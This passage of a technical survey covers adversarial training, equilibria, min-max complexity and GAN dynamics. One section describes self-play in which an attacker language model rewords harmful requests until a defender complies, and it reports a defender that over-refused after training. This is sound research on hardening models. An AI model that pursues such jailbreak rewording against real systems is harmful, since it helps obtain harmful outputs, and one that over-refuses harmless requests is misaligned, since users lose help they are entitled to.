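So far, the attacker has maximised the same loss that the defender minimises. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a mistake. Both sides care about classification errors, but an answer is either right or wrong, so the error rate has no useful gradient. Developers instead use a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suitably scaled, this loss is never below the error, so a defender who makes it small also makes errors rare, but an attacker who makes it large is not guaranteed to cause errors.

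Suppose there are ten possible labels and the attacker can produce either of two outputs:

| | Correct label | Strongest wrong label | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Right answer |
| Second change | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong answer |

After the first change, the model's answer is still right, but its confidence is very low. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses this change over the second, which would have caused an error.

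Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one. A positive difference means an error, and the difference has a gradient. The attacker runs one search for each wrong label and keeps the change that gives the largest difference. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the altered input. Because the two sides have different objectives, the game the developer runs is no longer zero-sum. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying contest over errors is still zero-sum. They object to having both sides use the same smooth substitute for the error.

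In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the new method mainly reduced robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls. With standard adversarial training, accuracy against a 40-step attack peaked at 45.9% and ended at 39.5%. With the new method and the same number of search steps in training, it peaked at 45.2% and ended at 45.0%. Developers who already stop training at the best point would therefore gain little. The new attack was also used to test nine leading classifiers, and the resulting accuracy figures were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust classifier still classified about 71% of images correctly under attack.

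*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes robust overfitting to an imbalance between the two players. After the developer reduces the size of the training steps, the network memorises features that don't hold up on new images. The results of Robey and colleagues don't rule this out, because a stronger attacker could also restore the balance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument for separate objectives.

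The change also weakens the optimisation view a little. Danskin's theorem applies when the attacker maximises the defender's own loss. If the attacker maximises something else, a step that lowers the loss on the current altered inputs may raise it once the attacker responds. The developer is still solving an optimisation problem, but it now contains a second one, and a Stackelberg game can be written in the same form.

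### Training two language models against each other

Attackers reword harmful requests until a language model answers them. A developer can collect these rewordings and train the model to refuse them, or train an attacking model alongside it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches. In the self-play version, an attacker revises requests, a defender complies or refuses, and both keep learning. Their objectives conflict over harmful requests, where the attacker succeeds by getting a harmful answer. The defender must also answer harmless requests, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

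A defender trained alone against a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfectly harmless on them, and it did better at refusing than the self-play defender. But it overfitted to those attacks and did poorly on benchmarks of a different kind. The self-play defender started badly, improved as the attacker changed, and ended up considerably more robust. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender kept succeeding, but its revisions often drifted from the original request, and faithfulness fell to about 60%.

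Co-training therefore worked better than training on fixed attacks when the attacks were unfamiliar, but worse when they were familiar. It also didn't always keep the defender helpful. After self-play, one version of Llama 3.1 refused too many requests, and its compliance score was only 0.53. Letting the models reason privately before they replied raised the score to 0.94, though the effect varied between model families. A benchmark is also a fixed list of attacks, even if the defender has never seen it, so a harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished defender, as Dbouk and Shanbhag did when they designed a new attack for a finished mixture.

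### Who moves last

Mądry and colleagues define robustness as the loss after the attacker's best response, so in principle their formula already covers an opponent who adapts. If $S$, the set of allowed changes, contains everything a real attacker can do, and the search during training always finds the worst change, then a real attacker can't do better than the one in training, and calling the attacker a player adds nothing. Neither condition is certain to hold for a neural network, because the search is approximate and a real attacker may ignore the limits the developer chose.

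Whether this matters depends on whether anyone adapts after the developer has finalised the defence. Dirt on a camera lens doesn't adapt, so a developer who wants a car to recognise signs through a dirty lens can treat $S$ as a range of conditions, train for the worst of them and test on a representative sample. People who write malware, however, can study the finished detector and try new attacks. The detector's score against past attacks is then only an upper limit on how well it will do. The relevant measure is its exploitability, which testers can estimate only by searching for new attacks on that detector.

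Real attackers also have limits. Pinot and colleagues point out that an attacker with no costs could alter every image a self-driving car's camera receives on any trip, which they call "highly unrealistic". To predict what attackers will attempt, a developer needs to know what an attack costs them and what they gain from it, and the worst-case loss includes neither.

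## Whether an equilibrium exists and can be computed

Closeness to equilibrium makes sense as a sign of success only if an equilibrium exists and some algorithm could find it. On the one-programme view, it is a sign of success in every use, but the minimax theorem does not guarantee those conditions for a single pair of neural networks, which is what developers usually train.

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, illustrate the failure with the same function as Orabona, $f(x, y) = (x - y)^2$, where $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises, but they keep both variables between 0 and 1. If the minimiser moves first, its best choice is ½, which limits its loss to ¼. If it moves second, its loss is still zero. Because the two losses differ, no pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium.

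Randomising again restores an equilibrium, but only one mixture works. If the maximiser draws $y$ at random with mean $m$, the average payoff is $(x - m)^2$ plus the variance of $y$. The minimiser's best reply is $x = m$, which leaves only the variance. The largest possible variance between 0 and 1 is ¼, and only an even mixture of 0 and 1 achieves it. At equilibrium the maximiser therefore plays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the minimiser plays ½, and the value is ¼ whoever goes first.

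### Mixtures of networks

A pure strategy for a network is one setting of its weights, so a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over settings. In practice, a developer would train several networks and draw one at random each time. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives examples of GANs with no equilibrium in pure strategies.

In one example, the real data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation above 1, say 2. The generator turns standard normal noise $z$ into $wz + u$, where $|w| \le 1$, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. The discriminator gives every sample a score, and the scores of two samples can't differ by more than the distance between them. The payoff, as in a Wasserstein GAN, is the average score of real samples minus the average score of generated ones.

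The generator gets closest to the data at $w = 1$ and $u = 0$. Real samples then tend to lie further from zero than generated ones, so the discriminator's best score is $|x|$, for a payoff of 0.80. But if the discriminator keeps that score, the generator gains by shifting its samples away from zero. At $u = 3$ the payoff is −1.40, and the discriminator would do better with a different score. The same happens whatever the generator chooses, because the discriminator's best score is always the distance from some point, and the generator can always move its samples further from that point.

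Farnia and Ozdaglar prove similar results for other types of GAN, including the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the direction of the mismatch. In this example, one exists if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce, because the best score is then $-|x|$ and the generator's best reply is to stay narrow and centred on zero.

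Mixing also gives the original example an equilibrium. If the generator draws $u$ from a normal distribution with variance 3, its samples have variance $1 + 3 = 4$, exactly like the data, and no discriminator can tell them apart. This is a mixture of infinitely many generators, but Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a moderate number of generators and discriminators is enough for an approximate equilibrium. Memory usually limited their experiments to five of each, and the weight on some members of the mixture shrank during training.

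Developers rarely train mixtures, yet single pairs of networks often work well. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) explains this by arguing that one large network can stand in for a mixture of small ones. In the example, a single generator with two noise inputs, $z + \sqrt{3}\,z'$, produces the same distribution of samples as the whole mixture, though it exceeds the limit on the weights. More generally, a wide network can run several small discriminators side by side and average their outputs, or use part of its noise to pick a small generator at random. The payoff may be convex-concave in what the networks compute even if it isn't in their weights.

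Gidel and colleagues prove that a single pair can then reach a kind of approximate equilibrium, under three main conditions:

- The payoff must be linear in each player's model, meaning the function or distribution that its network represents. A Wasserstein GAN meets this condition, but the original GAN, with its logarithms, doesn't.
- A network that generates samples must take a single number as noise and use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.
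- The guarantee covers only opponents with far fewer weights. For an error of $\varepsilon$ and a network with $p$ weights, the opponent's size grows roughly like $\varepsilon\sqrt{p}$. Leaving aside a constant and a logarithm, a network with a million weights and an error of 0.1 is safe only against opponents with about a hundred.

Another experiment, with 16 noise inputs, tested a case the theorem does not cover. Two networks played a smoothed version of Colonel Blotto, in which commanders with equal armies divide their soldiers among three battlefields. As training went on, a best response gained less against them. The networks learned to avoid splitting their soldiers evenly or concentrating them on one battlefield, since an opponent can beat either allocation by focusing on two.

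An equilibrium certainly exists for a GAN if some generator can reproduce the training data exactly, because the discriminator can then do no better than give every sample the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that such a generator would have memorised its training set, and that the limits developers place on generators usually prevent this. To test whether real training reaches an equilibrium, they trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. The generator could not have improved its payoff at an equilibrium, but in all six cases it quickly did, and its images became much worse. Schäfer and colleagues had already found that the discriminator could improve its payoff when the generator was frozen, so in these experiments neither side was playing a best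 response.

### Local solutions

Since a true equilibrium may not exist, many researchers look for locally optimal points instead. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own strategy slightly. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) shows that even a local Nash equilibrium can fail to exist. If one player chooses $x$ to minimise $\sin(x + y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, every stationary point is either a maximum in both variables, which the minimiser would leave, or a minimum in both, which the maximiser would leave.

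Jin and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong model because, in the standard formulations of GANs and adversarial training, the minimiser chooses first and the maximiser replies. A global min-max point consists of the minimiser's best choice, given that the maximiser will reply, and the maximiser's best reply to it. Such a point always exists if the payoff is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. In the first example, it is $x = ½$ with $y = 0$ or $y = 1$.

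Their local version allows the maximiser a small reply. A point $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local min-max point if, for every small enough $\delta$ and all $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$,

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \le \max_{|y' - y^*| \le h(\delta)} f(x, y'),$$

where $h(\delta)$ shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. The first inequality means that $y^*$ is a local best response. The second means that the minimiser can't gain by a small move once the maximiser has adjusted to it.

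The two definitions differ for $f(x, y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ at $(0, 0)$. If $y$ stays at 0, the minimiser gains by moving to $x = 0.1$, which lowers the payoff to −0.01, so this isn't a local Nash equilibrium. But if the maximiser replies with $y = 0.1$, the payoff rises to 0.03 and the minimiser has lost by moving, so it is a local min-max point. Every peak of $\sin(x + y)$ is also a local min-max point, because the maximiser can undo any small move.

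| Payoff | Point | Stationary? | Local Nash? | Local min-max? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2 - y^2$ | (0, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$ | (0, 0) | Yes | No | Yes |
| $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$ | (0, 0) | Yes | No | No |
| $(x - y)^2$ on [0, 1] | (0.3, 0.3) | Yes | No | No |
| $(x - y)^2$ on [0, 1] | (½, 1) | No | No | No |

The third row is the example in which Schäfer and colleagues' two players converged. The last row is a global min-max point, but gradient training couldn't stay there. With $y$ fixed at 1, the minimiser would move up from ½, because its gradient doesn't account for the maximiser then jumping to 0. This function has no local min-max point anywhere on the square.

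Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium for GANs, a compromise between Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. Each change to the generator is judged after the discriminator has adjusted to it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the adjustment. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very high penalty gives the Nash equilibrium and a penalty of zero gives the Stackelberg equilibrium. The developer must choose a penalty in between, so the definition of success depends on that choice.

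Stationary points are the easiest target. If each player's choices form a closed, bounded and convex set and the payoff is smooth, at least one stationary point always exists, provided the definition counts only moves that stay inside the set. Daskalakis and colleagues use an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. Such a point always exists if $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. At (0.3, 0.3) in the fourth row, the maximiser gains only 0.0025 by moving 0.05, but 0.49 by moving to 1. If $\delta$ is about as large as the set, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

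### Why general-sum equilibria are hard to find

Nash proved that every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. Computer scientists use a complexity class called PPAD to describe the difficulty of such problems, in which a solution is guaranteed to exist.

The defining problem of the complexity class PPAD concerns a graph of $2^n$ nodes joined by arrows. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and two short programs compute the next and previous nodes. Given one node where a line starts, the task is to find another node where a line starts or ends. One must exist, because the graph is finite and the known line can't return to a node it has already visited. But following that line could take almost as many steps as there are nodes, which for $n = 100$ would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

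PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into the End-of-the-Line problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD can be efficiently translated into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, as two groups of researchers showed in work published in 2009. In two-player zero-sum games, linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, study zero-sum games between two teams whose members randomise independently. They show that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two players on each team. If a single controller for each team could randomise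 over the team's joint moves, the game would again have two players, and an equilibrium would be easy to compute. The difficulty comes from teammates being unable to coordinate their randomisation, and Anagnostides and colleagues offer it as an explanation for why some natural learning methods fail to converge in such games.

### Min-max problems

Two networks with opposite payoffs have no teammates, so a stationary point might at least be easy to find, as it is for a single network. Suppose a single network's loss ranges from 0 to 1 and its gradient changes at a rate of at most 1. While the gradient is longer than $\varepsilon$, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least $\varepsilon^2/2$. There can be at most $2/\varepsilon^2$ such steps, or 20,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however many weights the network has.

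The argument fails with two opposed players, because one player's step lowers the payoff and the other's raises it. Daskalakis and colleagues explain the difference with a long path of moves, each of which benefits the player who makes it. If both players minimise the same function, its value falls along the path, so the value at a point shows how far along the path that point is. Designing a hard problem would then require computing that distance for every point, which is itself hard. If the players are opposed, the value can alternately fall and rise by one, and be the same after a thousand moves as at the start. The path can therefore be very long without the function's values showing where it leads.

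"The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization" (2020) proves that finding an approximate stationary point of a min-max problem is PPAD-complete. But the proof uses joint constraints, where the choices open to one player depend on what the other has chosen, such as a requirement that $x$ and $y$ stay close together. GANs and adversarial training don't normally have joint constraints. For example, the limits on a generator's weights don't depend on the discriminator's weights.

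*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) closed this gap by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player's available choices don't depend on the other's choice. Earlier proofs for general-sum games made one player imitate the other. This is harder to do when the players have opposite payoffs, because the player being imitated gains by moving away.

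Bernasconi and Castiglioni combine two hard problems. They encode a logic circuit in the payoff and represent each of its values by a pair of numbers, one for each player. A pair stands for 1 if its numbers are far apart and 0 if they are close together. At any stationary point, either all the values fit the circuit, which solves the first problem, or the numbers in some pair are close together when they should be far apart. They design the payoff so that such a pair reveals a solution to the second problem. Finding a stationary point is therefore at least as hard as solving one of the two.

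PPAD-hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if some PPAD problems have no fast algorithm. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) proves a lower bound without that assumption for algorithms that, like gradient methods, learn about the payoff only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. For any such algorithm, some smooth payoff requires exponentially many queries in the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between queries. The table compares min-max optimization with easier problems.

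| Problem | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise one smooth function | Approximate stationary point | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Min-max, convex in $x$ and concave in $y$ | Approximate global solution | Polynomial in the number of variables and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Min-max, concave in $y$ only | Approximate local solution | Polynomial in the number of variables and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Min-max, neither | Approximate stationary point | Exponential in the number of variables, in the worst case |

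The third row also shows how much the 2020 proof relied on joint constraints, because that proof applies even to payoffs that are concave in $y$, which are tractable when each player's range does not depend on the other's choice.

The payoffs used to prove hardness are artificial, but they needn't be complicated. In June 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for payoffs with no term more complex than a product of two variables, and with each variable in at most three terms (*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, 2026). Anagnostides and colleagues independently proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs the same month.

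*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) shows that very precise solutions are hard to compute even if each player controls a single number. But in this case the lower bound on queries grows only like $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for deterministic algorithms, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error, so a millionfold gain in precision raises the bound a thousandfold. The exponential bound requires many variables, which neural networks have.

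These results affect the eight uses differently. Two-player poker has linear payoffs in suitable variables, so it is hard because of its size. Adversarial training of a neural network generally belongs in the last row of the table. However, a perfect attack search would turn it into ordinary minimisation of a function that may have kinks, whereas GAN training can't be simplified this way.

### What structure can guarantee

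A lower bound for the worst case doesn't show that any particular GAN is hard to train. The usual reply to the hardness results is that practical problems have structure that the worst cases lack. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, give this reply a precise form. They prove that gradient training of two networks converges quickly to an equilibrium, with high probability, under the following conditions:

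- Each network has one hidden layer, and its units respond smoothly to their input, which excludes ReLU.
- The payoff is strongly convex in the minimiser's outputs and strongly concave in the maximiser's. Roughly, it curves by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The players affect each other only through products of their outputs.
- The training inputs have length 1 and are varied enough to cover all directions.
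- The initial weights are random draws from normal distributions with suitably small variances.
- The hidden layers are very wide. With $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, the width must be at least of order $n^3/d$, times factors that depend on the payoff's curvature and on logarithms.
- The players take turns, with suitable fixed step sizes.
- An equilibrium exists.

The proof shows that the weights of very wide networks barely need to change from their initial values. Throughout that small region, adjusting the weights can still change the outputs in every direction, so training can't get stuck where the outputs are bad. Stationary points, global min-max points and equilibria therefore coincide, so the distinctions in the earlier table disappear. The number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

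These conditions are far from practice. CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images of $d = 3{,}072$ numbers each, so $n^3/d$ is about 40 billion hidden units. Comparable results for training one network need a width of order $n$. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that practical networks are usually deep and not always fully connected, though they consider their own choice of initial weights realistic.

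GANs fit the listed conditions poorly in other ways too. A discriminator takes the generator's output as its input, so the payoff isn't simply a product of the two networks' outputs. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis justify the last condition for GANs by assuming that the generator can match the data, but in Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments the estimated difference between real and generated data never reached zero, which they attribute to the limits on the generator.

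Since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, a system that violates them might still converge. Measuring how far the weights have moved, and whether small changes to them can still push the outputs in every direction, would help show whether the theory explains a given success. The smallest singular value of the matrix relating changes in the weights to changes in the outputs measures the second. Computing it at every step is impractical, but researchers could compute it at intervals, and repeat the training with wider networks to see whether it stays further from zero.

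The second is the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Researchers can estimate it by freezing each network in turn and training the other against it from several starting points. A large gain proves that the networks are not at an equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the search was too weak. Farnia and Ozdaglar ran a test of this kind by freezing the discriminators of six GANs. All six failed the test, although they had been producing recognisable digits and faces until then.

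## Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Even when an equilibrium is easy to find by hand, gradient training can fail to reach it. Suppose one player chooses a number $x$ to minimise $xy$ and another chooses $y$ to maximise it. Whenever one of the numbers isn't zero, the player who controls the other can gain by changing it, so the only equilibrium is $(0, 0)$. This is the Hamiltonian example from earlier, so players who take infinitesimal gradient steps circle this point forever. If they instead update simultaneously with a fixed step size, they spiral away from it.

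In simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with step size $\eta$, both players move at once:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

Squaring the two equations and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% a step, so players who start at distance 1 are at about 1.64 after 100 steps. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point. A full revolution takes about 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance. With $\eta = 0.01$ a revolution adds only 3%, but no step size brings the players closer. If they update alternately instead, with $y$ responding to the new $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ never changes, and they stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium.

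Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, found the same game in a small Wasserstein GAN. The data follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean $v$, the generator adds a number $\theta$ to its noise, and the discriminator multiplies each sample by $w$. The average payoff is $w(v - \theta)$, which has the form $xy$. In a simulation with a two-dimensional mean, gradient descent orbited the correct answer. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra discriminator steps made the orbit smaller, but none removed it.

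### Averages and final positions

The average of the players' positions behaves much better than the latest one. The update rule gives $y_t = (x_t - x_{t+1})/\eta$, so when we add up $y_0$ to $y_{T-1}$, the intermediate values of $x$ cancel. The same happens for the other player, and the averages are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{y_T - y_0}{\eta T}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}.$$

Players who start at $(1, 0)$ and take 100 steps of 0.1 end at about $(-1.41, -0.85)$, but their average position is $(-0.08, 0.24)$, only 0.26 from the equilibrium, because positions on opposite sides of the orbit cancel out. Longer runs also need smaller steps, because otherwise the spiral eventually grows faster than the number of steps $T$. After 10,000 steps of 0.01, the last position is still 1.65 from the equilibrium, but the average is within 0.03 of it. The regret theorem gives the same kind of guarantee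 for every convex-concave game, again only for the averages.

Neural networks don't meet that condition, and the average of two good sets of weights may be a bad one. Developers still often keep a moving average of the generator's weights, as Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) did in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. On $xy$ with steps of 0.1, a moving average that gives each new position 1% of the weight is about ten times closer to the equilibrium than the latest position, but it still spirals outwards.

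### Changing the step

The extragradient method, which Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, credit to a 1976 paper by Korpelevich on finding saddle points, makes each player look ahead. Both take a trial step and compute their gradients at the trial point. They then return to where they were and take the real step with those gradients. On $xy$ this gives

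$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(y_t + \eta x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \eta y_t).$$

The new terms, $-\eta^2 x_t$ and $-\eta^2 y_t$, pull both players towards zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance now shrinks by 0.99% a step, and after 100 steps the players are at a distance of 0.61 from zero, but every step needs two gradient computations.

Optimistic gradients need only one, because the player guesses the next gradient from the last two:

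$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

The rule predicts that the gradient will change by the same amount as it did in the last step. On $xy$ the result after 100 steps is also 0.61. The idea comes from on-line learning, where Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan used it to make average strategies converge faster. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that for payoffs of the form $x^\top A y$, the latest position also ends up close to an equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that when $A$ is square and invertible, this distance shrinks exponentially to zero with a fixed step size.

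*Training GANs with Optimism* also tested the method on networks. GANs learned to produce six-letter DNA sequences from a known distribution, with 50 training runs for each combination of method and learning rate. Optimistic versions matched the distribution better than ordinary gradient descent with or without momentum. They also did better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five, which fits the explanation, since a gradient is harder to predict after the opponent has moved five times. On CIFAR-10 photographs, an optimistic version of Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, reached a higher automatic score than Adam itself. The notes from a lecture Daskalakis gave the following year, *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics* (Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues, 2018), make a weaker claim, that the images were comparable in quality to those from other popular methods.

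Another repair is to penalise each player for moving away from a reference point. Suppose the penalty is $\gamma/2$ times the squared distance, with $\gamma = 0.1$ and the starting point $(1, 0)$ as the reference. With steps of 0.1, the players converge to $(0.01, 0.10)$, a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference. If they then make that point the new reference and repeat the process, each round divides their distance from the equilibrium by about ten. A larger $\gamma$ stops the rotation sooner but leaves the players further from the equilibrium, while $\gamma = 0.01$ is too small for them to converge with steps of this size. Magnetic mirror descent, covered in the next section, relies on the same kind of penalty.

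Symplectic gradient adjustment, which Letcher and colleagues tested on differentiable games, uses second derivatives to estimate the rotating part of the motion and turns the step inwards, without needing a reference point. On $xy$, this adds a pull towards $(0, 0)$. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large networks, so *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria* (Vater, Foglia and colleagues, 2025) approximates them from successive gradients. On a small task modelled on CLIP, a system that matches images with captions, this version reached similar losses in less computing time.

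| Method on $xy$, from $(1, 0)$ with steps of 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps | Where it came from | Where researchers carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 | Minimising one function | GANs and other differentiable games |
| Average of those positions | 0.26 | Repeated zero-sum games | GANs, as a moving average of weights |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | Saddle-point problems in optimisation | GANs |
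| Optimistic gradients | 0.61 | On-line learning | GANs |
| Pull towards the starting point, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.55 | Convex optimisation | Card and board games; GANs, as a penalty on the discriminator |
| Symplectic adjustment of strength 0.5 | 0.01 | Differentiable games | Image-and-text matching |

The distances depend on the settings, so they aren't a ranking of the methods. The last two columns are better evidence for the one-programme view, which predicts that methods developed for one use will carry over to others. Extragradient and optimistic steps carried over to GANs with hardly any change to the update rule. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018), for example, compares Adam with an extragradient version of it for training GANs on images. The proofs don't carry over, because they concern payoffs far simpler than those of two deep networks.

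### Rules that must work in every game

The game $xy$ is zero-sum, and results for general-sum games are much less encouraging. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs, though they may depend on the player's own payoffs and on what everyone does. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no such rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers deterministic rules in continuous time, where the players' mixed strategies change smoothly in a way that depends only on the current strategies.

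Part of the difficulty is that a player who is already best responding can't tell whether the others are too. For some payoffs the others might have, current play is the equilibrium and no one should move. An uncoupled rule must therefore keep this player still whenever the player is best responding, even if the others have much to gain by moving.

Gradient descent-ascent is uncoupled, since each player follows the gradient of its own payoff. The theorem does not rule out uncoupled rules that reach equilibrium in all zero-sum games, where a player who knows its own payoff also knows its opponent's. The theorem also matters less for GANs than for agents that belong to different companies, because a GAN's developer writes both losses and can use a method that takes derivatives of both, such as symplectic adjustment.

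Randomness and memory together remove the obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (2006) shows that if a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, players who remember only the last two rounds can reach one with probability 1. A player repeats its action if no player changed action between those two rounds and its own action was a best response to the others. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Once the players have played the same equilibrium two rounds in a row, none of them changes action again.

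The rule searches by trial and error. With ten players who have two actions each, random choices produce a given combination twice in a row about once in a million attempts. The rule also stops at the first equilibrium it finds, so in Hi-lo it may end at the one with a payoff of 1 instead of 10.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction on what players know. They prove that there are games in which no rule leads from every starting point to a Nash equilibrium, if the rule is continuous, deterministic and memoryless. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors. The row player's payoff comes first:

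| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. A path runs from Top and Left to Top and Right, Centre and Right, Centre and Middle, Bottom and Middle, Bottom and Left, and back to the start. Every mixture along this loop is also an equilibrium. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all mixed strategies doesn't, a continuous rule can't draw the whole space onto the loop, just as one can't shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it. Even if the rule takes most starting points to the loop, some must lead elsewhere.

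A game with a continuous loop of equilibria is unusual, and almost any small change to the payoffs leaves only isolated ones. Milionis and colleagues show that a suitable rule then exists, but it's of little practical use because it requires computing an equilibrium in advance and then moving every player straight towards it. Computing the equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and they conjecture that finding any such rule is equally hard. The topological impossibility also extends to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it holds even if players could still gain up to about 0.09, and small changes to the payoffs don't remove it.

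### Measurements of GAN training

These theorems show that training can fail in some games, but not that GANs are among them. Berard and colleagues so measured whether training rotates in real GANs and where it ends up. They trained networks with the non-saturating loss and with a Wasserstein loss on numbers drawn from two overlapping bell curves, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

Near the end of training, the players' motion is approximately linear and is described by a matrix with complex eigenvalues. In Berard and colleagues' convention, positive real parts mean that nearby play moves towards the stationary point, and imaginary parts mean that it rotates. On $xy$ the real parts are zero. The GANs usually had positive real parts and large imaginary ones, so they spiralled towards stable points. Toy examples such as $xy$ therefore capture the rotation in real training but leave out the attraction.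 A few networks ended at unstable points and performed just as well as those at stable points.

To check whether the stable points were equilibria, Berard and colleagues held each network fixed in turn and measured how the other's loss curved. At a local Nash equilibrium, neither loss can curve downwards in any direction. The generator's loss always did, so a small change to the generator's weights could have lowered it while the discriminator stayed fixed. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR-10, the discriminator's loss also curved downwards, so its final weights weren't a local best response and the point can't be a local min-max point either. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that generators could improve over thousands of further steps, and these measurements show that a tiny step would have been enough to improve them.

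Berard and colleagues compare the situation to a ball on a rotating saddle. The ball would roll off a still saddle, but fast enough rotation keeps it near the centre. The discriminator's response to the generator has the same effect, much like the counterattack in Schäfer and colleagues' small example. The generators produced good images at these points, so Berard and colleagues questioned whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

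### A GAN designed to converge

Huang and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose a loss for which they could prove convergence. They first replaced the usual discriminator with one that compares each generated sample with a real one, and made the loss depend on the difference between their scores. With an ordinary discriminator, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary, even if they cover only part of the data.

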